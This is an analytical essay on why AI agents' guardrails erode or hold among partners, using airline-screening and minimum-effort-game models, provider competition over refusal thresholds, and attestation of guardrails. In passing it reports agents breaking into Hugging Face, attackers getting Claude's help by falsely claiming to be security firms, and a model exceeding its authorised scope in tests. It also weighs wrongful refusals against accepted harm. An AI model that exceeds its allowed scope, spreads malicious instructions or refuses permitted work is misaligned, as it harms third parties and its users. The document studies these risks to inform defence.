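Magistrali and Shani's figures for this alert allow a rough estimate of the effect of committed escalators, agents that always escalate. With no committed agents, their formula gives a dismissal rate of about 24%. Six committed dismissers among 12 agents raise it to 48%. Six committed escalators lower it only to 22%, because even an agent that remembers no dismissals dismisses the alert 21% of the time. The ordinary agents were already near the cautious end of their range, so permissive peers could raise their dismissal rate much more than strict peers could lower it. The reverse might be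 true in a group that began by dismissing most alerts. The estimate also relies on a formula that understated the effect of real dismissers on the same alert.

Strict agents may also protect a group without persuading other agents. Microsoft Research reports that when it tested attacks on a network of agents, a small fraction of the agents adopted security-related behaviour that limited how far the attacks spread. An agent that refuses to pass on a malicious message protects any agents that would not have received it from another source.

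Doug and Mira also provide the clearest example of a strict agent changing a permissive one. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, where Doug saw that Mira had complied. Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to learn about their file systems. Mira first asked their owner which of them was right, then accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

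Both agents used the same model and served the same owner, so Mira had more reason to trust Doug than to trust a stranger's agent. Shapira and colleagues also found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. If the change lasted only as long as the conversation, Doug would have to give the same warning again the next time someone asked.

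## Airline baggage and the minimum-effort game: why strictness pays less among lax partners

Permissive peers can change an agent's judgement, as they did in the security-alert experiment, and they can also make strictness a poor investment. Guardrails cost money and slow down work, and they are worth less to the company that runs an agent if the same danger can arrive through a partner anyway. Economists have studied this with a model of airline security and a laboratory game. In both, careful parties may stop taking precautions even though they lose no customers to laxer rivals.

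### Bags from another airline

In December 1988, a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Someone had checked the bag in at Malta, and it reached the flight in London by way of Frankfurt. Nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) cite this case in *Interdependent Security*, where they present a model of airlines that exchange bags. When they wrote, every airline except El Al loaded transferred bags without screening them.

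The basic model has two identical airlines. Each decides whether to pay a cost *c* per trip to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. If it doesn't, there is a probability *p* that one of these bags destroys one of its planes, causing a loss of L. If its partner doesn't screen, there is also a probability *q* that a transferred bag destroys one. An airline's own screening reduces *p* to zero but has no effect on *q*.

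When the partner screens, the only danger comes from the airline's own bags. The airline can pay *c* or accept an average loss of *p*L, so screening pays if

*c* < *p*L

When the partner doesn't screen, an airline that screens pays *c* and still expects to lose *q*L. An airline that doesn't screen expects to lose *p*L to its own bags and, if those do no damage, *q*L to its partner's. Screening therefore pays if

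*c* + *q*L < *p*L + (1 − *p*)*q*L

which simplifies to

*c* < *p*L(1 − *q*)

The extra factor appears because a plane can be destroyed only once. With probability *q*, the partner's bag would destroy it anyway, so the airline's own screening would save nothing.

Suppose L is 1,000, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 150. These risks are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Screening is then worth 200 to an airline if its partner is careful and only 100 if its partner is careless. The table shows an airline's expected cost per trip.

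| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 150 | 650 |
| Airline does not screen | 200 | 600 |

An airline can't save money by changing its policy alone, whether both screen or neither does. Both situations are therefore stable (economists call them Nash equilibria), but each airline loses 150 when both screen and 600 when neither does. The airlines are equally averse to explosions in both situations, and only their expectations of each other differ.

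The cost of screening determines whether these expectations matter. If screening cost less than 100, both airlines would screen regardless of what their partner did. If it cost between 200 and 600, both would be better off if both screened, but each would save money by not screening, even if its partner screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a guarantee that the partner is careful would not solve it. Such a guarantee helps only when screening costs between 100 and 200. This range is narrow when few dangerous bags change planes. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, where *q* is 0.1, it runs from 180 to 200.

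An agent that inspects every document it opens but trusts what other agents report is like an airline that screens only its own bags. The orchestrators in Wang and Mannby's experiments worked this way. A careless sub-agent reduces the protection a company gets from a careful orchestrator. The company can replace its own sub-agent, but it can't replace another company's agent.

### Dangers that spread to many partners

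With more than two airlines, the risk from each partner depends on how the danger spreads. A bomb can explode only once, so a dangerous bag threatens only the airline that receives it. If there are *n* airlines and *k* of an airline's partners do not screen, Kunreuther and Heal's formula makes screening worth

*p*L(1 − *q*/(*n* − 1))ᵏ

With ten airlines and the same figures as before, this comes to about 120 when none of the other nine screens bags. That is slightly more than the 100 for an airline with a single careless partner, because the dangerous bags are now spread over more airlines.

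A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so each unprotected machine adds the full risk *q* to all the others. The value of protection with *k* unprotected partners is then *p*L(1 − *q*)ᵏ. With the same figures, it falls from 100 with one unprotected partner to 12.5 with four and 0.2 with ten. In a large network where nobody else has protection, it is worth buying only if it costs almost nothing.

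Agents resemble computers more than airlines in this respect, since a false report or a malicious instruction can reach many agents without being used up. Ash, for instance, could have sent the link to its editable constitution to any number of other agents. But an agent is exposed only to partners whose messages can reach it. Kunreuther and Heal similarly point out that a fire in a block of flats usually damages only nearby floors, so a resident has little reason to worry about whether the rest of the building has sprinklers. An agent that deals with a few counterparties therefore gets more value from its own guardrails than one that accepts messages from anybody.

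Careful partners make care more worthwhile in these examples because each party checks for something different. When the checks cover the same dangers, a partner's care makes one's own less worthwhile, as with the travel company that can leave the screening to the bank. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, where one more vaccination achieves nothing if the disease spreads only from person to person and everyone else has had the vaccine.

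The airline model also treats the risks as fixed, whereas an attacker can look for the easiest target. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to neighbouring houses, which gives the neighbours more reason to buy alarms too. If attackers can tell which agents have good guardrails, they may likewise concentrate on the others, which gives the operators of those agents more reason to improve their guardrails. Until they do, more of the attacks will reach careful agents through careless ones.

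### Tipping

When all the airlines have settled on not screening bags, a few of them may be able to get the rest to screen by starting first. Each airline that starts makes screening more valuable to the others, and once enough do, the rest follow out of self-interest. This process is called tipping, and the number of airlines needed to start it is the critical mass.

The formula for ten airlines gives this number. The table shows how much screening is worth to one airline, depending on how many of the other nine already screen.

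| Other airlines that screen | Value of screening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 3 | 142 |
| 4 | 150.3 |
| 5 | 159 |
| 9 | 200 |

At a cost of 150, the critical mass is four airlines. Once four have joined, a fifth gains slightly by joining too, and each new member gives the remaining airlines a stronger reason to join.

The four pioneers would also gain from acting together. If no airline screens, each expects to lose about 522 per trip. An airline that began screening alone would raise its expected loss to 552. If four began together, each would expect to lose about 440 even before anyone followed, because they would no longer endanger one another. But until the remaining airlines joined, each of the four would do slightly better by leaving the screening to the other three. The group therefore needs some commitment at the start, but not a permanent subsidy.

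Airlines differ from one another, as do AI companies. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to unequal parties and gives conditions under which a change by some members tips the others or sets off a cascade. Inequality can also leave a permanent mix of careful and careless parties. In the two-airline example, if screening cost one airline 80 and the other 220, only the first would screen. It would still expect to lose 580 per trip, 500 of it because of its partner.

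A regulator could start the process with a fine. With two airlines and a screening cost of 150, a fine of just over 50 for not screening would make screening the cheaper choice whatever the partner did. Neither airline would then pay the fine, whereas the regulator would have to pay a subsidy of the same size to both. Making a careless airline pay for the damage it causes to others would have a stronger effect, since each would then screen at any cost below (*p* + *q*)L, or 700. But this requires tracing the damage to its source. Kunreuther and Heal point out that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am 103. Tracing a harmful message through several companies' separate logs could also be hard.

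A careful airline can also act alone by refusing bags from airlines that don't screen. This removes its expected loss of 500 from transferred bags and makes its own screening worth the full 200 again, but the airline loses business from connecting passengers. In the two-airline example, an airline that both screened and refused bags would be better off than if neither airline screened, as long as the lost business cost it less than 450 per trip. The careless airline loses connecting passengers too, so it has a reason to start screening. Kunreuther and Heal propose this tactic but do not test it. The best evidence that it can work comes from experiments with the minimum-effort game.

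### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of people play a game in which the least careful member determines how much everyone can gain. Each player secretly chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and then earns

20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort) + 60

points. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 70. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10. As with the airlines, nobody gains by changing alone once all players have chosen the same number. There are therefore seven stable outcomes, and everyone prefers the one in which all choose 7.

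Groups of 14 to 16 players nevertheless fell quickly to the lowest effort, while pairs who stayed together often reached the highest. Varian's model does not explain this difference, because in it a larger group does worse only if its members are unequal. The players here all had the same payoffs but were uncertain about one another's choices.

A simplified version of the game with only the efforts 1 and 7 shows why group size matters. Choosing 1 always earns 70. Choosing 7 earns 130 if everyone else does the same and 10 if anyone doesn't, so it earns more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 15 partners who choose independently needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them. A large group can fall to the minimum effort even if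 every member is willing to choose 7 and is fairly confident that each of the others will too.

The minimum-effort game is harsher than the airline model because any effort above the group's lowest is wasted. In the airline model, a careless partner only reduces the value of screening. Agents will usually fall between these cases, since a guardrail that catches an agent's own errors is useful even when its partner has no guardrail.

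### Players who could choose their partners

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, tested whether players do better when they can avoid careless partners. Students at Maastricht University played 30 rounds of the game in groups of 8 or 24, with the same payoffs as in the original experiment. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else, while in the others, each player chose an effort and proposed whom to play with. Two players interacted only if both had proposed it. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among these partners and was multiplied by the share of the group the player interacted with. A player who dropped half the group could therefore earn at most half as much.

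The table shows averages over all 30 rounds. The last column gives earnings as a share of what the group would have earned if everyone had chosen 7 and played with everyone else.

| Group size and rule | Groups | Average effort | Lowest effort in group | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, fixed partners | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 61% |
| 8, chosen partners | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 88% |
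| 24, fixed partners | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 24, chosen partners | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 | 78% |

The small groups began with similar efforts under both rules, 5.66 with fixed partners and 5.99 with chosen ones. Four of the eight fixed groups then fell quickly towards the lowest effort, while nine of ten groups with chosen partners reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. The contrast was even greater among large groups, though there were only three of each kind.

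Exclusion brought this about. Players dropped their lowest-effort partner 38.5% of the time when that partner's effort was below their own, but dropped partners whose effort was at least as high as their own in only 0.6% of cases. Most of the dropped low-effort players chose a higher effort in the next round, and the others then let them back in. By the end, nearly everyone played with everyone, so an observer who saw only the later rounds might not have guessed that the threat of exclusion mattered.

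The theory that Riedl and colleagues used as a benchmark predicted that choosing partners would make no difference and that all groups would settle at the lowest effort. It assumed that players consider only their immediate gain, but in about half of cases, players who excluded someone lowered their own earnings in that round. In the large groups, interactions fell from 88% of those possible in the first round to 59% in the third. Total earnings were higher than in the groups with fixed partners only from the sixth round on.

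In the version published in 2016, Riedl and colleagues report that the result also held when they changed the payoffs and players' information. Choice helped even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player. This suggests that people respond to being left out as well as to losing money, but companies operating agents may care less about being left out.

### Language models in the same games

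Language models have done better than people at the minimum-effort game. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, ten players each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. The models came close to the best possible outcome 64% of the time, whereas people usually settle at an average effort of about 3 or 4. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models consistently chose high effort and scored well above people, probably because their choices varied less.

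This success did not extend to games in which a player gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The same 41 models came close to the best outcome for the group in only 0.5% of results when they drew on a shared resource, and in only 2.4% when they could contribute to a public good. The minimum-effort game resembles the airline example at a screening cost of 150, where an airline will screen if it is assured that its partner will. The other two games resemble it at a cost of 300, where that assurance is not enough. The results therefore give some hope that agents would keep up costly checks among careful partners, but little hope that they would do so when skipping the checks saves money whatever their partners do.

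The high scores may also depend on the partners, because each of Kumar and colleagues' games apparently used copies of a single model, which are likely to reason alike. Even copies have trouble in larger groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told copies of a model that they were playing with one another but did not let them communicate. Pairs did better than the game-theoretic baseline in most types of game, but most models fell below it in team games with three possible actions. Agents that serve different companies will often use different models. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) put four model families together in a stag hunt, a game in which a risky choice is rewarded only if the others make it too. They never coordinated without messages, but one-word messages raised their rate of cooperation considerably.

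Effort in a game also may not predict care in real work. Kumar and colleagues gave teams built from the same models a shared budget for analysing data and writing scientific reports. Models that chose higher efforts in the minimum-effort game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality.

Kumar and colleagues' players could not choose their partners, but agent marketplaces and the software that coordinates agents increasingly let agents choose theirs, according to *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026). That study examines whether agents prefer partners with personalities like their own when ability is held equal. In the Maastricht experiment, partner choice worked because players used it to punish low effort. If agents instead choose partners for their similar personalities, those choices would put no pressure on careless agents to improve.

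### Hidden thresholds, costly refusals and harm to outsiders

Players can punish low effort only if they can see it. In the 2011 experiment, every player could look up all the others' past choices. Even without that history, the payoff rule would let a player work out the lowest effort among their partners from a single round's earnings. An agent's safety threshold, by contrast, has an effect only when a dangerous request arrives. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and a lax agent passed on half of these, a counterparty would need about 1,400 dealings for an even chance of receiving one, and would still have to recognise it. Unless a company can verify its partner's guardrails directly, it can't easily tell a careful partner from a lax one that hasn't yet passed on a dangerous request.

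Excluding careless partners also raises a strict player's earnings immediately only when few partners are careless. Suppose a player in a group of eight chooses 7. If one partner chooses 5 and the other six choose 7, the player earns 90 points by keeping everyone and 6/7 of 130, or 111, by dropping the careless partner. If four partners choose 5, the player earns only 56 by dropping them. About 60% of the Maastricht players chose the highest effort in the first round, so the experiment did not show whether a careful minority could convert a group that began mostly careless. A strict agent may also depend on a partner that it cannot replace, such as the only bank that holds a customer's account.

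The threat of exclusion also works only if there are later rounds in which to exclude someone. In the last round, between one and four players in each large group with chosen partners abandoned the highest effort. Two agents that deal with each other only once, through accounts their operators can easily replace, are in the same position as those players. Longer relationships between companies would give the companies more reason to be careful, but an operator may need weeks to improve a guardrail, whereas a student in the experiment could choose a higher number in the next round.

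All these remedies rely on careless parties suffering from their own carelessness. A careless airline can lose its own plane, and a player who chooses 1 limits their own earnings. Much of the harm from AI agents would fall on people outside the arrangement, such as the owner of a stolen card. In the airline example, if an airline bears only a share *s* of the loss, screening pays beside a careful partner only if 150 < 200*s*, so *s* must be above 75%. Once outsiders bear more than a quarter of the loss, mutual screening is no longer stable, and no critical mass of careful airlines will lead the rest to screen.

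Letting agents choose their partners doesn't solve this problem, because the outsiders don't do the choosing. Riedl and colleagues note that, in theory, a group could split into separate circles, each with its own level of effort. No lasting split occurred in their experiment, because excluded players earned more by raising their effort and returning. But permissive agents rejected by strict ones could still work with one another. The strict agents and their principals would then be safer, but a harmful request that needed only permissive agents would succeed as easily as before.

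## Competition between AI providers over what their agents will do

The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model lost nothing to rivals by screening bags, although careless partners made the screening less useful. An AI provider can also lose customers when its agent refuses work that another company's agent accepts. This gives the strict provider a commercial reason to loosen its own safety threshold, and its rivals may then do the same, creating a race to the bottom. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted policies that allow them to relax their precautions if competitors are lax. Since July 2026, however, both have mostly become stricter.

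### What a refusal costs a provider

Suppose that 2% of a provider's customers meet a refusal that matters to them in a given year. Half of these leave for a more permissive rival, and each customer is worth $1,000. Averaged over all its customers, strictness costs the provider

0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 per customer

If the provider accepted the refused requests, it would keep this money, but some of the requests would cause harm. Loosening its safety threshold is profitable if the provider's share of the cost of that harm is below $10 per customer.

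Liability determines the share of the damage that the provider bears. Suppose one customer in 100,000 would use the looser agent to do $4 million of damage, an average of $40 per customer. If lawsuits and lost reputation make the provider bear a tenth of the damage, loosening costs it $4 per customer and saves it $10. Other people bear the remaining $36. Loosening loses the provider money once it bears more than a quarter of the damage.

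If a provider's rival is strict, refused customers have nowhere else to go, so being strict costs the provider nothing. But if the provider loosens, it can attract half of the rival's refused customers, which is worth $10 per existing customer if the two companies are the same size. These customers bring their doubtful requests with them, which raises the provider's harm costs by half, from $4 to $6. The table shows the loosening provider's gain or loss per customer, compared with a market in which both are strict.

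| | Rival strict | Rival permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Provider strict | $0 | −$10 |
| Provider permissive | +$4 | −$4 |

Whatever the rival does, the provider earns more by loosening, yet both companies lose $4 per customer if both loosen. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the airlines faced when screening was expensive. If harm from its own customers cost the provider more than $10 instead of $4, it would stay strict regardless of its rival. Between about $6.70 and $10, it would stay strict only if the rival did too, so a believable promise from the rival could keep both strict. With several rivals, a single permissive one can attract the refused customers if its model can do the work.

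Some customers may also pay for caution. A bank might prefer an agent that refuses doubtful payments, because the bank has to refund the victims. If one customer in ten paid an extra $80 a year for a strict agent, strictness would bring in $8 per customer, and the net cost of staying strict while a rival is permissive would fall from $10 to $2. That is less than the $4 the provider would pay for harm if it loosened its agent, so it would do better to stay strict.

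Easy switching doesn't always add to the pressure on a strict provider to loosen, because a customer who can choose a model for each request has no need to leave. If customers could move all their work at no cost, nine tenths of those who met an important refusal might leave, and strictness would cost the provider $18 per customer. If customers took only their refused requests elsewhere, and these were worth $30 a year for each customer affected, strictness would cost 60 cents per customer. Hugging Face switched in this way when it gave its attack log to GLM-5.2. The strict provider then has little reason to loosen, but another model may still carry out the request it refused.

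### Two reasons for fewer refusals

A provider that refuses less may be accepting more risk, or it may have become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The table compares a provider's original agent with two possible successors on 1,000 hypothetical requests about cybersecurity, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe.

| Agent | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests accepted | All refusals |
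|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 10 | 270 |
| Higher threshold, same judgement | 90 | 25 | 165 |
| Better judgement | 75 | 10 | 165 |

The refusal rate falls from 27% to 16.5% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two changes apart. But the agent with the higher threshold accepts 15 more unsafe requests, while the agent with better judgement accepts no more than before. Competition rewards both changes because both let the provider keep customers it had wrongly turned away. The worry is that providers will raise the threshold, which may take an afternoon, rather than improve the agent's judgement, which may take months of research.

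Refusal rates from successive generations of a model can show whether a race to the bottom is under way only if the tests include both safe and unsafe requests. For a useful comparison, testers would send the same requests to each generation through the product that customers use, since a provider can change the guardrails without changing the model.

### Trusted access

A provider can also reduce wrongful refusals through a trusted-access programme, in which it verifies certain customers, such as security researchers, and lifts some restrictions for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require, lists trust-based access as a possible safeguard against malicious users, alongside refusals and monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology and chemistry,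 in which trusted users get exemptions from the classifiers that screen for dangerous material.

Giving trusted users a less restricted model can look like loosening the rules for everyone. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* carried a headline about OpenAI making its GPT-5.6-Cyber model less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers. Tests run from one of these researchers' accounts would record fewer refusals, even if nothing had changed for the public.

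In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose verified customers sent half of the 180 safe requests that the original agent refused. Accepting these would reduce wrongful refusals to 90, the same as with the higher threshold. The agent would still accept only ten unsafe requests, unless an attacker took over a trusted account or a trusted customer misused theirs.

Trusted access can also make it cheaper for a provider to stay strict with everyone else. If three quarters of the customers who would have met an important refusal are verified, only 0.5% of all customers still meet one, and strictness costs $2.50 per customer instead of $10. Loosening the rules for the public would still cost the provider nearly $4 per customer if most of the harm came from people it had not verified. A provider that would otherwise have loosened its rules to compete with a permissive rival could then afford to stay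 strict.

Verification takes time, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack, when it had already found another model. But verification can catch lies that an agent would have trouble detecting by itself. The GTG-1002 attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies, and a programme of this kind would have required proof.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to loosen the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it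 must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support this claim.

When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism focused on the sentence saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the conditions immediately after that sentence. They rule out the simplest kind of race, because if every developer followed the same clause, none could loosen its requirements first or become more permissive than the rival it was responding to.

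One developer without such a clause could still lead the others to loosen their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI has a threshold of 5% for some kind of request and a rival releases an equally capable model with a threshold of 40%. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective would allow it to raise its own threshold to anything below 40%. The most permissive developer's threshold would thus limit how far the others could raise theirs.

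In such a case, the condition about overall risk is the main limit on loosening restrictions. OpenAI could argue that loosening them adds little risk, because anyone it refuses can already go to the rival. That argument is reasonable only if the rival's model can do the same tasks. The clause compares models by broad levels of capability, and two models might both have High capability in cybersecurity even though only one can break into a well-defended network. Loosening restrictions on the stronger model would then let people carry out a kind of attack that they could not have carried out with the rival's.

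Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when the company doesn't invoke the clause. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other developers' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The requirements to acknowledge a change and to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's seem to apply only to formal adjustments, so outsiders might not notice when this comparison influences a decision.

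OpenAI's own rules require it to announce any formal adjustment, so one would be easy to notice if the company followed them. In August 2026, it announced stricter measures instead. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework, strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development. The rewrite could also change the clause on competitors.

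### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by withdrawing a promise. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

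Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. So the change was either preparation for a race to the bottom or an early step in one, not a response to a particular rival loosening its protections.

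Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
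| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that case for theirs | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A company with a clear lead loses little by delaying, because its customers have no equally good model to switch to. A company also loses less by delaying when its competitors are strict. The difficult case is a close race with one lax competitor. That competitor can release Anthropic from both of its commitments to delay, even if all the others are careful, so the commitments themselves behave like a weakest-link system.

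The policy governs when Anthropic stops developing or releasing models, not what a released model refuses, so the February change doesn't mean that Claude began accepting more dangerous requests. In the same document, Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do.

The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse in private. Anthropic may still proceed largely because its models add little to the risk that others already impose, but it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

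The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments. The calculation about refused customers supports this criticism when a provider would stay strict only if its rival did too. Such a provider needs to believe that the rival won't change its mind, and a company that has withdrawn one commitment is less convincing when it offers another. thezvi does give Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly.

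He also credits the earlier policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. According to GovAI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's early promises thus seem to have raised standards elsewhere, at least for written procedures, before the company decided it could not keep all of those promises alone. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

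### Stricter practice since July 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Business Today, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped any work on its forthcoming Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules.

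OpenAI began selling Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra, and said in its launch announcement that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is a direct sign of a provider holding its threshold. But AISI's later tests suggest that Astra was well ahead of earlier models at attacking networks, so a refused customer would have had trouble finding an equally good alternative. A provider loses least by being strict when customers have nowhere better to go. A competitor offering the same ability with fewer refusals will provide a better test.

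OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back such models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. OpenAI probably lost sales because of the delay. The delay is weaker evidence about thresholds for customers' requests, because the reported problem was an agent that exceeded its instructions, not one that accepted harmful ones.

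Anthropic's largest step came at the end of November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. The release pause is especially relevant to competition over refusals, since a company racing to the bottom would have released the models with its existing classifiers.

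The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's policy clearly required, since the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A few weeks before the delay, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which apparently triggered its commitments about highly capable models. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so the commitment that depends on a significant lead may not have applied.

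There are reasons not to give Anthropic's pause too much weight. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines. Amodei called the delays costly but did not have to show what they had cost. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that he had earlier defended Anthropic's record by citing a four-month delay of Mythos and the company's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that choices like these came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

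The timing suggests that both companies became stricter together because the Hugging Face attack, and the later discovery that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems, made the danger more visible and probably raised the expected cost of another failure. In the earlier calculation, a provider whose expected cost rises from $4 to $12 per customer becomes strict whatever its rivals do. The autumn of 2026 therefore shows that the expected cost of a failure can outweigh competitive pressure for several months, not that competitive pressure is weak. The balance could change again if memories of the attack fade.

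### Pressure to become stricter

Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

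He gives no figures and is defending his own company's strategy. But the mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can change employers. It can also work against Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work over several months and was moving more than 100 others.

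Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the November delay. This is weak evidence that caution helps a provider commercially, since unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the preceding weekend and may have affected the price. Even if shareholders welcome a delay that lowers the risk of a ruinous accident, customers may still go to a competitor when the agent refuses their work.

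Besides voluntary restraint, Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and to limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. He calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer, so the shorter period may partly reflect caution about an untested rule. One would also expect a company to accept a longer delay when its competitors must delay too.

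*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Such a law would let the leading US companies be strict without losing customers to one another, but it would protect them less against open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI. In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei also called for coordinating with China on AI safety while continuing to limit exports to it.

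## Agents that demand proof of a counterparty's guardrails

Laws and competition may make some providers stricter, but an agent that deals with another company's agent still needs to know how careful that particular agent is. Learning this from experience is slow because dangerous requests are rare. A strict agent could instead practise conditional cooperation, which means dealing with a counterparty only if its safeguards meet a stated standard. It would then need evidence that the safeguards are running, such as an attestation, which is a verifiable signed statement of which code ran.

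### Proving that a guardrail ran

A developer can advertise a guardrail and then switch it off, weaken it or set it up wrongly. Customers can't inspect the agent to check, because its prompts and code are usually trade secrets. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a system that proves which guardrail ran without revealing the agent's prompts or code.

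The system uses a trusted execution environment, in which the hardware isolates a program so that other software on the machine can't read or alter it. Phones use the same technology to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent it to customers. One isolated area is known as an enclave. In the hotel example, the travel company could use an enclave to prove something to the bank's payment agent as follows:

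1. The travel company puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper, a program that all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls must pass through, and loads the wrapper into an enclave.
2. The hardware measures the wrapper by computing a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The company loads its private agent into the enclave. This happens after the measurement, so the agent's own code and prompts stay secret.
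4. The payment agent sends a request. The travel agent drafts a response, and the guardrail checks it.
5. The wrapper computes a second hash from the request and the response together. The hardware then signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the travel company can't reach.

In symbols, the payment agent receives the response together with

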